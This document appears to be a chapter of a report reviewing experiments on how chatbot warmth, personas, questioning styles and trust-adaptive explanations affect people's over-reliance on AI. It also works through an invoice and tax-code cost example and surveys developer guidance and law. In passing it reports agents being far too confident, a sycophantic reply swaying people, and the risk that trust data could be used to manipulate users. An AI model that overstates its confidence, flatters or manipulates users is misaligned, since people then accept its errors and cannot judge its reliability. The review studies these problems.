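Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran the most direct test of warmth in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question appeared beside a chatbot's answer, and every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening compliment and a friendly offer to explore the subject further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

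The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its wrong answers (p = 0.03). Someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept it from the warm one about two thirds of the time. The studies of Iris, Johanna and Johan couldn't provide this kind of evidence.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large (1.9 times the odds) and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more lenient in general, not worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect across all answers could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so it needs confirmation in a larger experiment.

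Whether an answer got checked depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. People checked right and wrong answers about equally often, and warmth made no detectable difference. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less, although the researchers asked about trust only after the task, which may have influenced the replies. If checking is this habitual, a change of tone is unlikely to make people who never check start doing so.

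In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) hoped that a persona could bring users' delegation closer to the agent's reliability. Their 57 participants read a scripted conversation with a search agent about coffee and heart health. The agent's scientific persona used statistics and technical terms, while its friendly persona used emojis, jokes and everyday language. One of the agent's three replies contained a factual error, and each reply linked to two pages with accurate information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

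The persona had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the agent, how accurate they were, how much they trusted it, how satisfied they were or how many different links they opened. But people loaded the source pages more times with the friendly agent. Those with low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) instead opened links more often with the scientific agent. Degachi and colleagues suggest that these people may have found the scientific replies hard to understand and looked for help.

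The result on page loads is fragile. Thirty-eight of the 57 participants opened no link, while four loaded source pages more than 20 times each, so a few people could have produced the whole difference. The statistical model estimated 18 quantities from 57 people. It also assumed that the variance in page loads would be about equal to the mean, but it was about 16 times as large, which makes chance differences look significant. One estimate implies that the friendly agent multiplied some users' page loads by a 31-digit number, a sign that the model had too little data.

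The null result on reliance is just as uninformative. Each participant saw only one wrong reply, so the comparison of over-reliance rests on about 28 decisions per persona. If about half of the participants accepted the error, the difference between personas would have to be at least 37 percentage points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A persona that led a fifth more people to accept a false health claim would probably have gone unnoticed.

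Degachi and colleagues propose that an agent for people with low health literacy could write warmly when it is confident and coldly when it is not. Its tone would then carry information about accuracy, unlike ordinary warmth. But users would have to work out what the change in tone meant, and people with high health literacy seemed to respond to the two styles in the opposite way. The agent would be easier to understand if it stated how sure it was.

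### Agents that ask questions

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes research that found people sometimes go along with an AI that tells them things instead of asking questions, because it sounds knowledgeable. A sceptical or questioning persona might therefore make them think for themselves.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 98 people, who judged whether 40 claims were true. After a first answer, participants could ask for advice in one of eight styles and then change their minds. For example, for the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, the direct style gave the evidence that Knight co-founded Nike, while the questioning style asked how Nike and ASICS were connected.

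Across all the styles, accuracy rose from 56 per cent before the advice to 72 per cent after it. Direct evidence and step-by-step explanations helped most. The questions didn't detectably improve accuracy, and they took people about 18 seconds longer per claim than direct evidence did. Participants became more confident with every style, including those that didn't make them more accurate. The style they liked most, which surrounded the evidence with distracting context, didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

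This doesn't show that questions are useless, because the questioning style withheld the key fact, and someone who didn't know how Nike and ASICS were connected learned little from being asked. An agent could give its answer and evidence first, then ask what would show the answer to be wrong. Each style also had its own five claims, so the claims themselves may explain some of the differences. A deliberately absurd style raised accuracy by 18 points, but its text about "noble and mild" gases still contained the true facts, so the gain isn't evidence that absurdity helps.

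Two other studies offer limited support for questioning personas. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting decisions. When the AI stated its confidence, people followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Reflective questions prompted more critical thinking, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI played devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing. But junior members described the effect on outcomes as subtle, and one thought deciding without the AI would take less energy.

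### Agents that adapt to users' trust

A sceptical agent is useful to someone who believes everything it produces, but not to someone who already rejects most of it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested agents that treat these users differently. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

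Trust at the start of a problem strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis. Doctors with high trust accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent for doctors with less trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent for doctors with more trust.

The adaptive agent gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used simulated advice, but the last one used a small version of Meta's Llama model and had 30 people in each group. The table covers cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

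| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Giving everyone the same explanations worked less well. Doctors' diagnoses became less accurate when they always saw reasons for the AI's answer. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw reasons against its answers than if they saw none. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced mistakes. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking", when no extra thinking took place, did not help.

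This is the best evidence that an agent's manner can reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the comparison is imperfect. The interventions changed people's later trust, so the groups' low-trust and high-trust moments came from somewhat different people and problems. Improvements across all the disagreements were smaller.

Such an agent would also be hard to build for a workplace. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few employees would tolerate, and the researchers couldn't infer it well from behaviour. The best of their five methods correlated at 0.51 with reported trust, and all five were poor at identifying when trust was very low or very high.

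Whether high trust is a mistake depends on how reliable the agent is. The simulated assistants were right 64 or 71 per cent of the time, so a trust rating of 9 out of 10 was too high. If an agent is right 98 per cent of the time, giving trusting users reasons to doubt it would mostly waste their time. As Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, the agent should respond to the gap between trust and reliability, which means someone has to measure both. They also warn that developers could use information about trust to manipulate users, and recommend telling people that the agent is tracking their trust.

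### When mitigations backfire

Designs meant to prevent over-reliance often make people reject good advice too. The table gives the results on the logic questions, and the implied sensitivity, for the three designs that Bo and colleagues tested.

| Design | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
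| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Only the reminder brings delegation closer to reliability. Highlighting prevented more over-reliance than the reminder did, but people also left much good advice unused. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, withholding the answer cut the share who moved towards good advice at all from 91 to 67 per cent.

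People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had made the right decision. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly relied on themselves or the AI than after they had chosen correctly. The reminder was the only design in which people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that a disclaimer could even increase some users' trust, because they take it as a sign that the system is open about its limits. Links to sources may have a similar effect. One participant in Degachi's study was satisfied because the agent had supplied links, but did not open them. A company that adds warnings and links should therefore measure whether people find more errors, not whether they approve of the features.

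*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI less when its introduction described values it might have. Whether that is an improvement depends on which suggestions they rejected.

Changing users' incentives may bring delegation closer to reliability than changing the persona would. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could decline to answer. People with access to AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them follow the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less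 often than people without AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show whether the same incentives would make people reject good advice.

### One agent, two tasks

Suppose a company's agent matches invoices to orders correctly 98 per cent of the time and assigns tax codes correctly 70 per cent of the time. If it does 100 of each, it makes 2 invoice errors and 30 tax errors. Each uncaught error costs £20, and a check costs £1 and catches 80 per cent of errors.

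| What employees check | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £640 | £640 |
| Everything | £200 | £128 | £328 |
| Tax work only | £100 | £160 | £260 |

Under the checking rule, a £1 check is worthwhile only if the agent is less than 93.75 per cent reliable. A check saves an average of £4.80 on a tax code but 32p on an invoice. Employees who check only tax work let through £32 more in invoice errors than those who check everything, but spend £100 less on checks.

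Employees can't learn this pattern from a persona that is equally confident or equally modest about everything. If Maya sounds sure of all its work, they will skip every check and the company will lose £640. If it sounds unsure of everything, they will check everything, at a cost of £328. If its manner is between the two, they might check a random share of the work. The cost would then fall in a straight line from £640 to £328 as that share rises, never reaching £260. Accurately stating Maya's overall reliability doesn't help either, because employees who know only that it is right 84 per cent of the time will check everything.

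If employees already suspect that tax is harder, a general change of tone can help by luck. An employee who believes the agent is 99 per cent reliable on invoices and 95 per cent on tax will check neither. If a more modest manner lowers both beliefs by three points, to 96 and 92 per cent, the employee will check only tax. If it lowers them by six points, the employee will check both. The employee's own knowledge creates the difference between the tasks, and designers can't count on every employee having it.

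The agent could state how its accuracy differs between tasks: "I match invoices correctly 98 times in 100. I get tax codes right 70 times in 100, so please check those." *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) provides some support for this approach. In its experiments, people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether they delegated a task. Beliefs formed on one task carried over unevenly to others, so putting many functions behind one interface could lead people to delegate tasks the AI does poorly and keep those it does well. The paper recommends task-specific feedback. It doesn't establish that a written track record would lead people to check the agent's work in the least costly way, which would need an experiment with real errors and costs.

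A company could find a difference this large with little data. Suppose it thoroughly audits 20 invoice matches and 20 tax codes, and tells employees to check the agent's work on either task if the audit finds three or more errors in it. Given the agent's true error rates, the audit would sort both tasks correctly about 96 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a task at 95 per cent accuracy from one at 93 would take a much larger audit. The company would also have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the agent began work on an unfamiliar kind of transaction.

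Telling employees which individual tax codes are doubtful would save this company considerably less than telling them which task the agent does poorly. Suppose the agent marks 40 of the 100 tax codes as doubtful, and these contain 27 of the 30 errors. Employees who check only those 40 reduce the total cost from £260 to £248.

### Should designers remove humanlike cues?

Designers could also remove the name, portrait and small talk, since these carry no information about reliability. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests reducing even minor cues, such as typing indicators and text that appears word by word, where they create an illusion of human behaviour. The strongest experimental support is that a warm chatbot made people accept more wrong answers. Removing warmth could also protect accuracy, because training models to be warm made some of them less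 accurate. If Maya's manner encourages vague instructions, as Johanna's and Johan's seemed to, users might give a plainer agent clearer ones.

The main argument for keeping humanlike cues is that people may otherwise avoid the agent. *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes an experiment in which operators at a pharmaceutical company carried out maintenance tasks with a voice assistant. One version of the assistant spoke like an experienced colleague, and the other spoke in short commands as the machine under repair. Operators called the colleague "friendly" and "supportive", and the machine "cold" and even "aggressive". Most appreciated the humanlike version, although some experienced operators preferred the shorter instructions.

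Ratings of trust, workload and usability did not differ significantly between the two versions, and neither caused anyone to fail a task. Operators seemed to second-guess the machine more, and one became angry and "defiant". Vasiliu and Guarese think a little friction of this kind could counter over-reliance, but removing every humanlike cue would go too far. The experiment can't show whether second-guessing helps, because the assistant's predefined instructions contained no errors to find, and doubting them would only have slowed people down.

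The persona may also have mattered less than the employer's endorsement. At the start of each task, the assistant asked for a password that the researchers had described as secure, and nearly everyone said it aloud. Vasiliu and Guarese suggest that people trusted the assistant because the company had endorsed it. If so, a company can't rely on a cold voice to make staff cautious about a tool it has told them to use.

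They also suggest starting new operators with a humanlike assistant and making it plainer as they gain experience. This could help beginners feel comfortable, but it would most reassure the people least able to notice a mistake. Similarly, in the study of financial advice, beginners who saw the adviser as more humanlike also saw less risk in following it.

Friendliness may also make advice easier to understand. Some of Degachi's participants found the scientific agent hard to follow, so they struggled to judge whether to trust it. The friendly version used everyday language, but it also used jokes and emojis. An agent can use plain words without a human name or a sense of humour, so this finding is better evidence for clear writing than for a humanlike persona.

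Whether warmth does more good than harm depends on the agent's accuracy. Suppose users accept 60 per cent of right outputs and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and warmth doubles the odds of accepting either, roughly in line with Yazan's estimates. Warmth then raises these rates to 75 and 57 per cent. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, users accept about 14 more right outputs and one more wrong one per hundred outputs. Warmth is then worthwhile unless accepting a wrong output does about 17 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. If the agent is right 70 per cent of the time, users accept about ten more right outputs and five more wrong ones, and warmth becomes harmful once that ratio reaches about two. Maya's cheerfulness might therefore be useful for invoices but harmful for tax codes.

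As a compromise, designers could keep the agent's manner pleasant, have it write plainly, and show its track record next to each task. The neutral chatbot in Yazan's experiment was fairly warm, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, so designers may be able to drop the compliments and emojis without making the agent seem cold. No experiment described here has tested this combination.

### What developers and lawmakers ask for

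Developers' guidance mostly concerns what an agent says about its confidence. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", citing Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with the system's actual users.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, goes further by ranking outcomes. In the 2025 versions, the order from best to worst is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this standard, an agent that hedged on all 100 invoice matches would do worse than one that hedged only on tax. An October 2025 revision also discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

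Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Reliance is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, such as when they ask for code without wanting to learn how to write it, but not when it works against their interests. An employee could therefore leave invoice matching to the agent. Both documents describe goals, though, and agents in the experiments on long tasks were still far too confident. Companies that build on these models can also choose the name, portrait and job title.

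Laws on humanlike AI deal more with identity and emotional dependence. Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 cover services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. They would require providers to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, to remind users of this if they show signs of excessive dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules' main focus is companionship, so an expense agent with a cheerful sign-off would probably fall outside it.

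The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and set August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty prevents people from mistaking an AI for a person, but Maya's users already know it is software. In the experiments on personal advice, people who believed an AI had written a sycophantic reply were influenced about as much as those who believed a person had.

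The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, are closer to what users need in the invoice example. Providers will have to state how accurate the system is and help the people overseeing it stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. Software that matches invoices would not normally count as high-risk, so its provider could meet the disclosure duty without telling anyone that three in ten of its tax codes are wrong.
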